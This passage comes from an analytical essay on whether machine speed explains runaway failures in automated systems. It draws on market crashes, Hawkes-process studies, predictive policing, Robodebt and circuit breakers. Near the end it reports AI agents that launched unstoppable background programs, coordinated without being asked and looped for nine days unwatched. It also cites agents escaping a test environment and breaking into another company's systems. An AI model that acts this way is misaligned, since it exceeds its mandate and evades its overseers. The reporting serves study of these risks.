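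Filimonov and Sornette assumed that the influence of a price change fades exponentially and fitted the model to windows of 10 to 30 minutes, so any later response looked like outside news. Hardiman and colleagues assumed that the influence fades much more slowly, following a power law, and fitted the model to two months of trading at a time.

If a charity counts the replies to an appeal for only one week after posting it, faster post will raise the count even if no more people reply in total. The shorter windows have the same problem. To test this explanation, Hardiman and colleagues generated artificial price changes with a ratio of exactly 1 and ever shorter reaction times, then analysed them with an exponential kernel and 30-minute windows. The estimates were below 1 and rose steadily, much like Filimonov and Sornette's. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*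 (2014) presents a method that assumes no particular kernel, which also gives a rising ratio for these futures when the window length is fixed.

Both teams agree that responses arriving within half an hour have increased. A supervisor who needs half an hour to act has to cope with those responses, so faster reactions make the job harder even if the ratio stays constant.

### Can a ratio near 1 be an error?

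A year after their first paper, Filimonov and Sornette replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) that Hardiman and colleagues' method had errors of its own, mainly because conditions change over two months. The ticket barriers at a railway station show how such changes can produce a ratio near 1.

Hardiman and colleagues use a formula which implies that, in a Hawkes process, the variance of the number of events in a long period is about 1/(1 − n)² times the mean. With no triggering the two are equal, and with n at 0.8 the variance is 25 times the mean. If passengers go through the barriers at random, at an average of 10 a minute for half the day and 30 a minute for the other half, the number per minute has a mean of 20 and a variance of 120. Chance accounts for 20 of the variance, and the difference between the busy and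 quiet halves of the day accounts for 100. The total is six times the mean, so the formula gives an n of about 0.59. With counts over ten-minute periods, the variance is 51 times the mean, which gives about 0.86. The true value is 0, because no passenger's arrival makes another's more likely, and the estimate gets worse as the period gets longer.

Filimonov and Sornette showed the same thing with the Hawkes model itself. They mixed random events that arrived at different rates, and the fitted ratio was close to 1. They also found that a few unusually long gaps between price changes can push the estimate up. In their view, the claim that markets always operate near 1 "cannot be supported". Hardiman and colleagues had corrected for the usual surges in activity at the start and end of each trading day, but this correction does not remove the difference between a calm week and a busy one.

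Later work let the background rate vary. With this change, Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, strongly rejected a ratio of 1 in the markets they studied. Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette (2021), in *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, found that the ratio for E-mini futures and the euro–dollar exchange rate was usually far from 1 and depended little on the length of the window. Assuming a constant background rate caused little error in the estimated ratio in windows of up to two hours, but could raise it by as much as 0.3 in windows of several days. The ratio also seemed higher at times of day when, they supposed, automated decisions dominated and there was little news.

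Sornette is an author of all these replies, so they are not independent of the 2012 paper they partly defend. They also face a problem that no choice of window removes. A model with a very flexible background can attribute a burst of trading to news when feedback caused it, while a model with a rigid background makes the opposite mistake.

In *Event definition and the branching ratio*, Lee (2026) found this trade-off in data on eight American shares from 2016 and 2017, and called the question of whether markets are close to 1 "not settled". Lee also found that some of the fastest apparent reactions come from the way the data feed combines prices from different exchanges. When a share's price rises by a cent, the feed may receive one exchange's new price a fraction of a millisecond before another's, and so record one move as two. These short-lived prices made up about half of all changes in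 the best available prices. With the duplicates left in, the model's estimate of triggering within one second is about three times as high. E-mini futures trade on a single exchange, so this error does not affect the estimates for them.

Lee recommends reporting the amount of triggering within one second and within ten seconds, which the data can pin down better than the total amount. These figures would also suit the argument about speed, which concerns how much a failure can grow before people can act.

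A ratio that looks steady may also hide short episodes of runaway growth. According to *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026), a model that assumes a constant ratio can return a value just below 1 for a record that includes a short episode at 1.35. A market that is usually stable but occasionally runs away would then look as if it were always close to runaway growth. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) similarly warns that a fit of exactly 1 to real data is a sign of changing conditions, a wrong kernel or a numerical problem.

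So the measurements do not show whether faster trading raised the gain. Even a settled ratio would only partly answer the question, because most of these studies count price changes without regard to their size or direction. A price that moves up and down by a cent all afternoon could have a high ratio without any crash. Automation also brought programs with similar strategies, which can raise a market's gain at any speed.

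### Crashes before high-frequency trading

Markets had runaway crashes long before trading was automated. On 28 May 1962 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by 5.7%, then regained the loss within days. Sornette and von der Becke accept that this crash has parallels with the one in 2010, but argue that it does not settle whether fast trading makes such crashes more likely. Because people did the selling in 1962, the crash is also evidence about feedback in general, not about automation.

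The crash of 19 October 1987 is a closer comparison because many large investors were following automatic rules. They used portfolio insurance, a strategy that tries to limit losses by selling shares or futures as prices fall.

Suppose a fund has $100 million and wants to keep at least $80 million. Its rule is to hold four times the difference in shares, so it puts $80 million in shares and $20 million in cash. If shares fall by 5%, the fund is worth $96 million and the difference is $16 million, so it can hold only $64 million in shares. Its shares are now worth $76 million, so it sells $12 million of them. If enough funds follow the rule, their sales push prices down and cause another round of selling.

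The Dow fell by 22.6% that day and took more than a year to return to its earlier level. The rule would have produced the same sales at any speed if prices had fallen by the same amount. The fall lasted a whole trading day and people could see it happening, so the loop did not depend on machines acting too fast for people to follow.

If Haldane is right that regulators had a better chance of preventing this crash than the one in 2010, speed made a real difference to what people could do. But regulators did not prevent the slower crash, which was much worse. These two crashes do not fit Haldane's suggestion that faster crashes may be more severe, though one pair cannot show how speed affects severity.

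### Buyers who cannot keep up

The rescaling argument fails when the forces pushing a system away from balance speed up but the forces restoring it do not. In a market, the slow restoring force may be the investors who buy when a price has fallen too far.

Suppose selling alone has a gain of 1.2, and over a minute bargain hunters buy £0.5 million for every £1 million sold in the previous round. If a round lasts a minute, the net gain is 0.7 and the fall dies out. If programs shorten the round to ten seconds, bargain hunters have a sixth of the time and buy only about £0.08 million. The net gain is then about 1.12, and the fall keeps growing.

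| Length of a round | Offset by buyers | Net gain | Total effect of a shock of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.50 | 0.70 | 3.3 |
| 30 seconds | 0.25 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 24 seconds | 0.20 | 1.00 | Grows without limit |
| 10 seconds | 0.08 | 1.12 | Grows without limit |

The sellers have changed only their pace, and the market has crossed the threshold. This is a serious problem for the critics because it shows that speed can cause a runaway failure as well as amplify one. The calculation is crude, since buyers who miss one round may still arrive in a later one, but by then they face more selling with the same amount of money.

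Some buyers have automated too, but Sornette and von der Becke point out that high-frequency traders end each day holding nothing. If a pension fund wants to sell shares and stay out of the market, somebody else eventually has to want to own them. That buyer may need to work out what the shares are worth or ask a committee for money, and may be no faster than buyers were in 1987.

Critics can correctly reply that the danger lies in the mismatch between the two speeds, which is part of how the market is built. Speeding up the buyers sixfold would restore the gain of 0.7, just as slowing the sellers would. The same was true of the overloaded computer service. But a critic who counts every difference in speed as part of the structure disagrees with the speed explanation only about the name. It seems better to drop the claim that speed only amplifies, and to say that it can create instability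 when it is uneven.

### When AI can leave first

Speed can also change what people choose to do. If a bank may be about to fail, customers who withdraw first get their money back, so knowing that others can withdraw faster is a reason to withdraw now. Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada model this kind of race in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024). The investors in their model are a mix of people and AI systems, and each one either pulls out or stays.

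Staying costs an investor c, and it pays b only if there is no crisis. Running costs and pays nothing. The system's resilience, θ, is the share of investors who must leave to cause a crisis. Nobody knows θ exactly, so each investor has to guess both how strong the system is and what the others will do. If everyone who tries to run succeeds, the model predicts a crisis whenever θ is below c/b. If staying costs half of what it may pay, that threshold is 0.5.

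People do not always get out in time, however. Danielsson and Uthemann assume that a person who tries to run succeeds with probability p, while an AI system always succeeds. If AI systems are a fraction μ of investors, the threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

With c/b at 0.5 and p at 0.6, a market with only human investors has a crisis when the financial system's resilience, θ, is below 0.3. The threshold rises to 0.4 if half the investors are AI systems, and to 0.5 if all of them are. A system with a resilience of 0.35 would therefore avoid a crisis if all its investors were human, but not if half were AI systems.

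In this model, the clumsiness of human investors protects the system, because money that fails to leave cannot cause a collapse. That is close to Perrow's idea of slack. The model does not include time, and it represents speed only as a better chance of getting out. A slow but perfectly reliable exit would raise the threshold just as much. So the equation supports only the claim that easier exits make a run more likely, which is narrower than the paper's wording suggests.

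AI has two other effects in their model. It gives investors more accurate information, which doesn't move the threshold but makes behaviour more extreme, so that almost everyone stays above the threshold and almost everyone runs below it. It may also give many investors the same information, which helps them coordinate on running without communicating. The authors compare this to portfolio insurance. This is the uniformity that the critics worry about, and it does not depend on speed.

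Danielsson and Uthemann mostly agree with the critics about causes. They think that excessive borrowing, the rush for cash under stress and the difficulty of seeing who is exposed to what have driven crises for centuries, and that AI amplifies these weaknesses. But their view of the consequences is closer to the speed explanation. They think a crisis that once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours, and they doubt that people can supervise systems at that pace. They also expect competition to push firms to remove human checks, because a firm that keeps them will be slower than its rivals.

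They expect AI to smooth out small daily fluctuations and make rare extreme ones worse, but their paper is theoretical and does not estimate either effect from market data.

### Fast traders in sharp price moves

Evidence from real markets is mixed on whether fast traders calm or worsen sharp price moves. Sornette and von der Becke reviewed several early studies. One, by Brogaard, found that high-frequency traders offered the best prices for most of the day and might reduce volatility. Another, by Zhang, found that volatility was higher where high-frequency trading was more common, especially when markets were uncertain. Neither study separates the effect of speed from that of the traders' strategies.

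Brogaard and colleagues (2018) studied high-frequency trading during extreme price movements. Danielsson and Uthemann cite their finding that fast market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, struggle when several assets suffer shocks at once.

The difference between one asset and several makes sense given how a market maker protects itself. When it has to buy a falling oil company's shares, it can sell shares in a similar company, so a general fall in oil shares costs it little and it can afford to keep buying. If both companies' shares are plunging and buyers for both have disappeared, it cannot easily make the second trade. Its computers can detect this in a few millionths of a second, and its quickest way to limit the loss is then to stop buying.

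## Slow failures that also escaped control

If people lose control only because machines outpace them, failures that take months or years should be easy to stop. The critics' fourth premise is that they are not. The faulty thermostat, the crash of 1987 and the quantitative funds' losses lasted from an afternoon to about a week. Failures that last for years are a better test because a shortage of time can't explain them.

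### Creeping crises

Researchers who study how governments handle emergencies call some of these failures creeping crises. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, define a creeping crisis as a threat to something a society values or depends on. The threat develops over time and in different places, gives advance signs and attracts varying amounts of attention, but the authorities never deal with it adequately. One of their examples is antibiotic resistance, in which doctors prescribe too many antibiotics, bacteria adapt over many years, and hospitals see resistant infections from time to time.

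The idea of a creeping crisis owes much to the sociologist Barry Turner's *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), which argued that small faults build up unnoticed during an incubation period before a disaster. Fast failures can have a long incubation too. Knight Capital's unused code sat on its servers for nine years before it caused heavy losses in 45 minutes. In a creeping crisis, the harm also arrives slowly.

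Boin and colleagues point out that a slow threat gives the authorities time to act, which helps only if they realise they need to use it. Their paper offers a definition and a list of research questions, but it does not test whether governments handle slow threats worse than sudden ones.

### How slowness can lengthen the response

The speed explanation treats R, the time people need to respond, as fixed. But R can grow in a slow failure, because people often respond to sudden changes and overlook gradual ones. Suppose a shop owner counts the till every evening and investigates if more than £50 is missing. The owner will notice a theft of £2,000 the same day. An assistant who takes £40 a day, six days a week, will have taken about £12,500 after a year without prompting an investigation.

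Many automatic safeguards can miss slow failures. For example, a price fall spread over a month would not have triggered the rule that halted E-mini trading during the Flash Crash.

A slow threat also has no moment when somebody must decide what to do. Boin and colleagues note that organisations usually have specialists who monitor known risks and others who respond to emergencies. A creeping crisis is neither an agreed risk nor an obvious emergency, so it may fall to neither group. A politician who takes it on also risks being asked why nobody did so earlier. If officials deal with one visible symptom, public attention may fade while the cause remains.

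Meanwhile, people may come to depend on whatever is causing the harm. Suppose a firm hands its payroll to a program that makes small mistakes. In the first month the firm could switch it off and pay everyone by hand. The off switch keeps working, but using it becomes more disruptive each year as the clerks who know how to do payroll by hand retire. After ten years, switching the program off would leave the whole staff unpaid. Boin and colleagues give cheap antibiotics, carbon-emitting vehicles and big data as examples of things that a society may keep despite the threat they create, because so many people rely on them.

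Waiting is sometimes the right decision, though. Many problems go away by themselves, and a government can lose the public's trust by taking drastic measures against a threat that never develops. Officials in the middle of a slow failure don't know whether their problem will go away.

### When each step looks normal

People can also get used to a fault. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) retells the case. Engineers had seen and documented erosion in the seals of the shuttle's booster rockets for years, and each safe return seemed to confirm that the erosion was acceptable. When engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned the night before the launch that the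 seals might fail in the cold, they had to show that the launch was unsafe, whereas once somebody would have had to show that it was safe.

A good record is weak evidence of safety. If a practice has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each time, people still have a better than even chance of using it 30 times without one.

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind such drift: pressure to deliver, false assurance from past success, organisational divisions that keep bad news from the people with authority, and regulators who grow too close to the industry. They argue that all four now operate at once in the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. These companies compete hard to release products. When a model passes its tests and causes no visible trouble, they take this as evidence that both the model and the tests are good. Concerns from safety staff may not reach the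 people who decide on a release. The companies also largely write and enforce their own safety policies.

The historical evidence is weaker than it looks, because all three cases that Barkett and colleagues chose were disasters (the other two are Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft). They acknowledge that such cases show how the drift works but not how often it ends badly. They also concede that the signs they see in AI companies are consistent with drift but do not prove it, since organisations that are learning also revise their policies. They suggest a test, which nobody has yet run, of whether the companies' policies change in response to new safety information, as learning would predict, or in response to competitors' moves, as drift would predict.

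They also cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That shows the risk is real. But it is hard to regard a break-in that makes the news as normal, so it may interrupt the drift.

Pressure to deliver is a kind of speed, but it makes people hurry, and the speed explanation is about machines. A company with slow software could still have rushed managers.

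### Patrols that find crime where they go

A feedback loop can also run so slowly that nobody sees it. Police departments use software that forecasts where crime will happen to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) examined what happens when the software learns from crimes that those patrols discover. Officers discover crime where the software sends them, the software learns from what they discover, and it sends them back. One well-known program, PredPol, assumes that crimes set off further crimes, as earthquakes set off aftershocks. It is related to the Hawkes models that researchers fitted to financial markets, but the loop in the paper comes from where police patrol rather than from crimes setting off other crimes.

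They represented this with an urn in which red balls stand for district A and black balls for district B. Each day somebody draws a ball at random, sends the only officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. No ball is added for the district the officer did not visit, even if a crime happened there.

Suppose that both districts have the same amount of crime. The share of patrols that each one gets eventually settles at a random level, and the number of balls of each colour at the start determines which levels are likely. If there is one of each, every split is equally likely, including one that sends 95% of patrols to A. If there are 60 red balls and 40 black, perhaps because of past policing habits, A's share will usually settle between 50% and 70%. In both cases, collecting more data does not move the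 estimate towards the true split, which is equal.

If the districts differ even slightly, the outcome is more extreme. Suppose that an officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance on a visit to B. Ensign and colleagues show that in the long run all the patrols go to B. If x is the share of black balls, new balls arrive in the ratio

black : red = 11x : 10(1 − x)

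The ratio of black to red balls in the urn is x : (1 − x), and the ratio among the new balls is always 1.1 times as high. Each new batch therefore tilts the urn further towards B, until hardly any patrols go to A. The factor of 1.1 corresponds to the loop gain. When the two districts have equal crime, the factor is exactly 1, and an early imbalance neither grows nor shrinks on average.

The proof does not cover how long this takes. If we start with 50 balls of each colour and ignore chance, B would get two thirds of the patrols only after about 1.4 million visits, or nearly 4,000 years at one visit a day. A loop that is certain to run away can therefore be harmless in practice.

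Patrols concentrate much faster with more realistic figures. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with estimated drug crime rates for the two districts of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents. The rates were 3.69 crimes a day in one and 2.82 in the other, so the busier district should have received 56.7% of the patrols. The researchers also removed 1% of the balls each day, because PredPol learns only from recent records. Within 1,000 simulated days, nearly all the patrols were going to the busier district.

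Residents also report crimes, and their reports do not depend on where the patrols are. When Ensign and colleagues gave reports and patrol discoveries equal weight, the urn no longer ran away, though it still settled on a modest error. Their formula gives the busier district about 60% of the patrols instead of the correct 56.7%. The calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, which they say is doubtful.

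Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discoveries. If 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B, the filter should ignore 90% of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. If both districts have equal crime, A then contributes 0.9 × 0.1 and B contributes 0.1 × 0.9, which are equal. The record then reflects the amount of crime rather than the number of patrols. Police could filter the data without changing the software. When Ensign and colleagues tried this with PredPol, in 300 simulated one-year runs, the forecasts fluctuated around the correct share. Without the filter, they had varied wildly from run to run.

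This evidence comes from a model, and real departments also use their own judgement about where to send people. But in the model, control is lost for a reason that has nothing to do with a shortage of time. A police chief could check the forecasts against the arrest records every day for ten years without discovering the fault, because the forecasts helped to produce the records and so the two would agree.

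### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is the best-documented slow failure of an automated system. Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led a royal commission into it, which is a public inquiry with strong legal powers. The account below relies mainly on the overview of her findings in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

Australians on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, and the law based each payment on what they had actually earned in that fortnight. Employers reported to the tax office how much they had paid each person, often for a whole year. The Department of Human Services compared the two figures by computer. If they did not match and the recipient did not explain the difference, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's fortnightly income.

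Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting that she had no income then. Her employer told the tax office that she had earned $13,000. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, this is $500 a fortnight. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar above $100, the system would calculate that she had received $200 too much in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, and would bill her for $2,600 that she did not owe. It could also add a 10% penalty.

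The department had compared these figures for years, but had treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. Under Robodebt the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes for work done five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

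Many people never responded. The department sent letters to the addresses it had on file, but former recipients had often moved. In 2015 trials, only about 40% of people made contact. Others logged in and confirmed the yearly figure, which was correct, but nobody warned them that the system would then average it.

The scheme began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and the government later extended it to five more. By the weeks before Christmas 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The department's staff had previously reviewed about that many files in a year.

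Estimates of the total harm vary with what they count. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. Mortgage Business reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, and The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly collected over A$750 million from 381,000 people. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says the commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

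### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 a briefing told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal prepared for the cabinet said that no new legislation was needed. It left out any mention of averaging, which had raised the legal doubts, and falsely claimed that the way of calculating payments would not change. The department launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the trials.

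Heavy public criticism followed within months. Several oversight bodies held inquiries and a tribunal ruled against the use of averaging in numerous individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia, but the scheme continued. In November 2019, nearly three years after the criticism became intense and five years after the lawyers' advice, the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone, according to a summary of the final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced every debt that relied on averaging to zero.

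### What the scheme lacked

Perrow's two dimensions explain little of this. The averaging rule was not complex in his sense, since lawyers understood what was wrong with it before anyone used it. Nor was the system so tightly coupled that people could not stop it. A debt notice can wait a week, and suspending the whole programme would have damaged only the government's savings forecast. Removing the officers did take away slack, because a person's silence now led automatically to a debt. This explains how so many wrong notices went out, but not why they kept going out after everyone knew about them.

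Robodebt had only some of the other structural features. It applied one rule to hundreds of thousands of people, so the errors did not cancel out. It had little self-reinforcing feedback, because one person's false debt did not cause another's. In that respect it resembles CrowdStrike's faulty update more than the Flash Crash.

Robodebt mainly lacked corrective feedback. A corrective loop needs someone to detect the error, a way to inform whoever controls the system, and a controller who acts on the information. Recipients, the department's own staff and the tribunal all detected errors, but the information either failed to reach the people in charge or made no difference when it did. Knight Capital's router had the same fault on a small scale, because it did not register that its orders were complete.

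The inquiry's recommendations support the same diagnosis. Many of the 57 in Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would fix the ways officials learn that something is wrong. One would set up a proper process for front-line staff to report problems and for managers to respond. Others would publish important tribunal decisions and bring them to senior officials' attention, give people a clear way to challenge automated decisions, and require departments to help the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. A body with the power to audit automated decisions would check the system from outside, much as residents' reports do in the policing model.

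A serious objection to using Robodebt as evidence for the critics is that ministers could have stopped it on any day, whereas a runaway failure is one that the people responsible cannot stop in time. Holmes found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation, and she blamed a political culture that treats people on benefits as a burden. On this reading, nobody lost control of the system, because it was doing what some of the people in charge wanted. Perrow made much the same argument about the 2008 financial crisis.

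Whether control was lost depends on who counts as responsible. The officials who hid the legal problem had not lost control, but the cabinet had approved a proposal that left the problem out, and the staff who saw the errors had no power to stop them. The institution as a whole, including the watchdogs meant to correct such mistakes, took years to respond. That is a loss of control, but its causes include people's motives as well as missing lines of communication. Better complaint channels would not have been enough if the people receiving the complaints preferred to ignore them.

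### A conversation that lasted nine days

A small experiment with AI agents avoids this problem because nobody in it had a reason to hide anything. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several agents email accounts, a chat server and control of their own computers, and over two weeks invited twenty researchers to try to make them misbehave.

One of the tests began with a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and an owner panicked and shut one down. It turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then decided to see if they could create a real loop.

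The researchers' first attempt failed. They asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, and it stopped after about three minutes. They then asked it to record the time of each check in the file it was monitoring, so that every check would cause a change. Ash started two background programs that had no instruction to stop, and reported that the setup was complete. In a third attempt, another agent, Flux, mistook its own messages for those of a twin, but the confusion ended after about six minutes.

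A researcher who owned neither agent told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. The exchange went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The agents also designed a protocol for coordinating their work without being asked, and Flux set up a scheduled task to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

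Each message prompted one reply, a branching ratio of 1, so the exchange neither grew nor died out. It averaged fewer than five tokens a minute, which is slower than most people type. The conversation was about as long as a short novel, and an owner could have read it as it appeared. It continued because the instructions contained no condition for stopping and nobody was watching.

The experiment is weak evidence of danger because the researchers set up the loop on purpose and told the agents to keep going, and the cost was trivial. Still, the owner reacted quickly to an exchange that looked alarming but was not a loop, while the real loop ran for more than a week. Shapira and colleagues are probably right to worry more about the background programs, which are harder to notice than a conversation and could keep running long after everyone had forgotten the request that started them.

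### What slow failures can prove

One clear counterexample would refute the claim that speed is necessary, and the market crash of 1987 is already a fair one. The cases in this section add support, but each has a flaw: the policing loop is a model, Robodebt involved people who did not want to stop, and the agents' conversation was harmless.

A defender of the speed explanation could apply it to these cases too if "too fast" means only that the response took longer than the harm. Robodebt, for example, could issue a notice in moments, while the courts needed years. Every failure that people do not stop in time fits that definition, so the explanation could never be wrong. It would also give no reason to look at the machines instead of the courts.

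If Robodebt had sent a tenth as many notices each week and stopped on the same day, it would have harmed roughly a tenth as many people, because it was repeating a mistake, as Knight's router did. But a slower scheme would have produced fewer complaints and might have lasted longer. The 2015 trials caused no outcry, even though they showed that most people were not responding. The outcry came when the scheme was sending 20,000 notices a week.

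Slow failures show that a system can escape control without speed, but they don't show that speed is harmless in fast failures, where people have less time to intervene. Extra time would have done little for Robodebt's victims while the warnings went unheeded. But Knight's staff were trying to stop their router, and extra time might have saved the firm.

Slow failures that became famous are also a biased sample, because a faulty benefit rule that a clerk notices in its first month doesn't lead to a royal commission. If people catch most slow faults early and few fast ones, speed matters a great deal, even though some slow faults last for years. Testing this would require a count of the faults that people caught in time, and nobody has made one.

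## Which features interventions should target

The critics conclude that people should first change the features that let a failure grow, then try to slow it down. An intervention can act on a system's pace, slack, loop gain, complexity or uniformity of reaction, and acting on each has different effects.

Suppose forty hospitals buy surgical gloves from one wholesaler, and each leaves the ordering to an AI agent. Every half hour the agents check the wholesaler's delivery time. If it has grown, they order extra boxes in case it grows further, which runs down the stock and lengthens the delivery time again. At nine one evening a hospital orders 1,000 boxes more than usual. Half an hour later the agents order another 1,200 between them, then 1,440, with each round 1.2 times the last (a loop gain of 1.2). When staff arrive at seven the next morning and switch the agents off, 20 rounds have passed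 and the extra orders total 225,000 boxes.

| Target | Change | Loop gain | Rounds before staff act | Extra boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.2 | 20 | 225,000 |
| Pace | Agents check every hour | 1.2 | 10 | 32,000 |
| Complexity | Clearer information lets night staff stop the agents in five hours | 1.2 | 10 | 32,000 |
| Loop gain | A cap makes every agent order less extra | 0.8 | 20 | 5,000 |
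| Uniformity | Half the agents ignore the delivery time | 0.6 | 20 | 2,500 |
| Slack | The wholesaler keeps 2,000 spare boxes | No loop starts | 0 | 1,000 |

These numbers are illustrative, and the ranking depends on how large a change one assumes for each target. If the agents checked only every five hours, two rounds would pass before morning and the total would be 3,640 boxes, fewer than if the gain were cut to 0.8. Variety among the agents would not necessarily halve the gain. If half of them ignored the delivery time and the rest ordered twice as much as before, the gain would still be 1.2. With a gain below 1, though, the total hardly depends on when staff notice.

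### Slowing the pace

Delays and rate limits reduce the number of rounds of automated action that happen before people can respond. They work best on a machine that repeats a mistake, because halving its speed then halves the harm. *Moore's Law vs. Murphy's Law in the Financial System* (Lo, 2017) notes that Knight Capital built up unwanted positions without any cap on volume.

Rate limits delay those with a good reason to hurry, such as a hospital that needs gloves at ten in the evening after a train crash. They also fail if they apply to each machine separately and the number of machines can grow. Forty agents that may each send ten orders an hour can send 400 in total, and a hospital can get around its limit by setting up a second agent.

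Stock exchanges normally process orders one at a time as they arrive. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that this design drives traders to compete on speed. They propose frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price.

Suppose one trader's computer reacts to news a ten-thousandth of a second sooner than another's. If the exchange processes orders as they arrive, the faster computer wins every race. In a batch auction, its lead matters only if the news arrives so late in the interval that the faster order makes the auction and the slower one misses it, about one time in a thousand. Otherwise the trader who offers the better price wins.

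Batch auctions held every tenth of a second would not give supervisors time to think. Prices in the Flash Crash fell for about 13 minutes, long enough for 7,800 such auctions. The auctions would not have broken the feedback loop involving the mutual fund's selling program either, because the program responded to the previous minute's volume. They would, however, change how traders compete. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues suggested that traders would offer to buy and sell more at each price, which would make the market less vulnerable to small flash crashes. This is a reasonable inference from their theory, but it is not evidence from a market that has tried batch auctions.

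### Pauses that people see coming

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses activity when a measured quantity moves too far. The five-second halt in E-mini futures in 2010 seems to have worked, but China's circuit breaker in January 2016 did not.

From the start of 2016, China halted share trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large Chinese shares rose or fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. The rule closed the market on 4 January and again three days later. That day, the German broadcaster DW reported, the index reached the 7% limit one minute after the first halt ended. The market had been open for less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

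Analysts and investors quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) thought the two limits were too low and too close together. The regulator denied that the rule was the main reason for the slump but admitted it had done more harm than good. A later study, *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts delayed the market's adjustment to news and increased its volatility.

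A bank example shows the likely reason. Suppose a branch announces that it will close for the day once customers have withdrawn £50,000. Few people care when the total is £5,000, but at £45,000 everyone who needs cash that week hurries to the counter, and their withdrawals make the branch close.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this "magnet effect" mathematically. Investors cannot sell during a halt, so as one approaches, some sell early to avoid being stuck with unwanted shares. The price then has to fall further to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer. The paper also examines E-mini trading between 2013 and 2020. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article, volatility and trading volume rose as the market neared a halt, and volatility rose faster as the halt got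 closer.

The data fit the model, but they do not prove that the breaker caused the rush, because a market close to a 7% fall is volatile with or without a breaker. Chen does not want to abolish the rule. He told Vereckey that regulators should base the limit on how much a market normally moves, and look for signs that trading has broken down instead of relying on the price alone. He saw no obvious signs of such a breakdown before the American breaker halted the market four times in ten days at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a breaker can help investors overall if irrational speculation is a more important reason for trading than sensible sharing of risk.

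Few traders would rush to avoid the E-mini halt, because being unable to sell for five seconds costs them almost nothing. The Chinese closure stopped them from selling until the next day, which can ruin somebody who has borrowed money. Traders could also watch the price approach the 5% limit all morning. They could not watch the E-mini halt approach in the same way, because it depended on whether waiting orders would move the price too far at that moment.

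### Halts that set off other halts

After the Flash Crash, American regulators added a rule that pauses trading in a single share or fund when its price moves outside a set band. The rule faced a hard test on 24 August 2015. Before the market opened, bad news from Asia had pushed prices down and E-mini futures had reached their limit of 5% below the previous close, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015).

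Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves, had the worst trouble. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that trading paused at least once in 302 of 1,569 ETFs. They blamed a surge in trading combined with the withdrawal of firms that normally offer to buy and sell.

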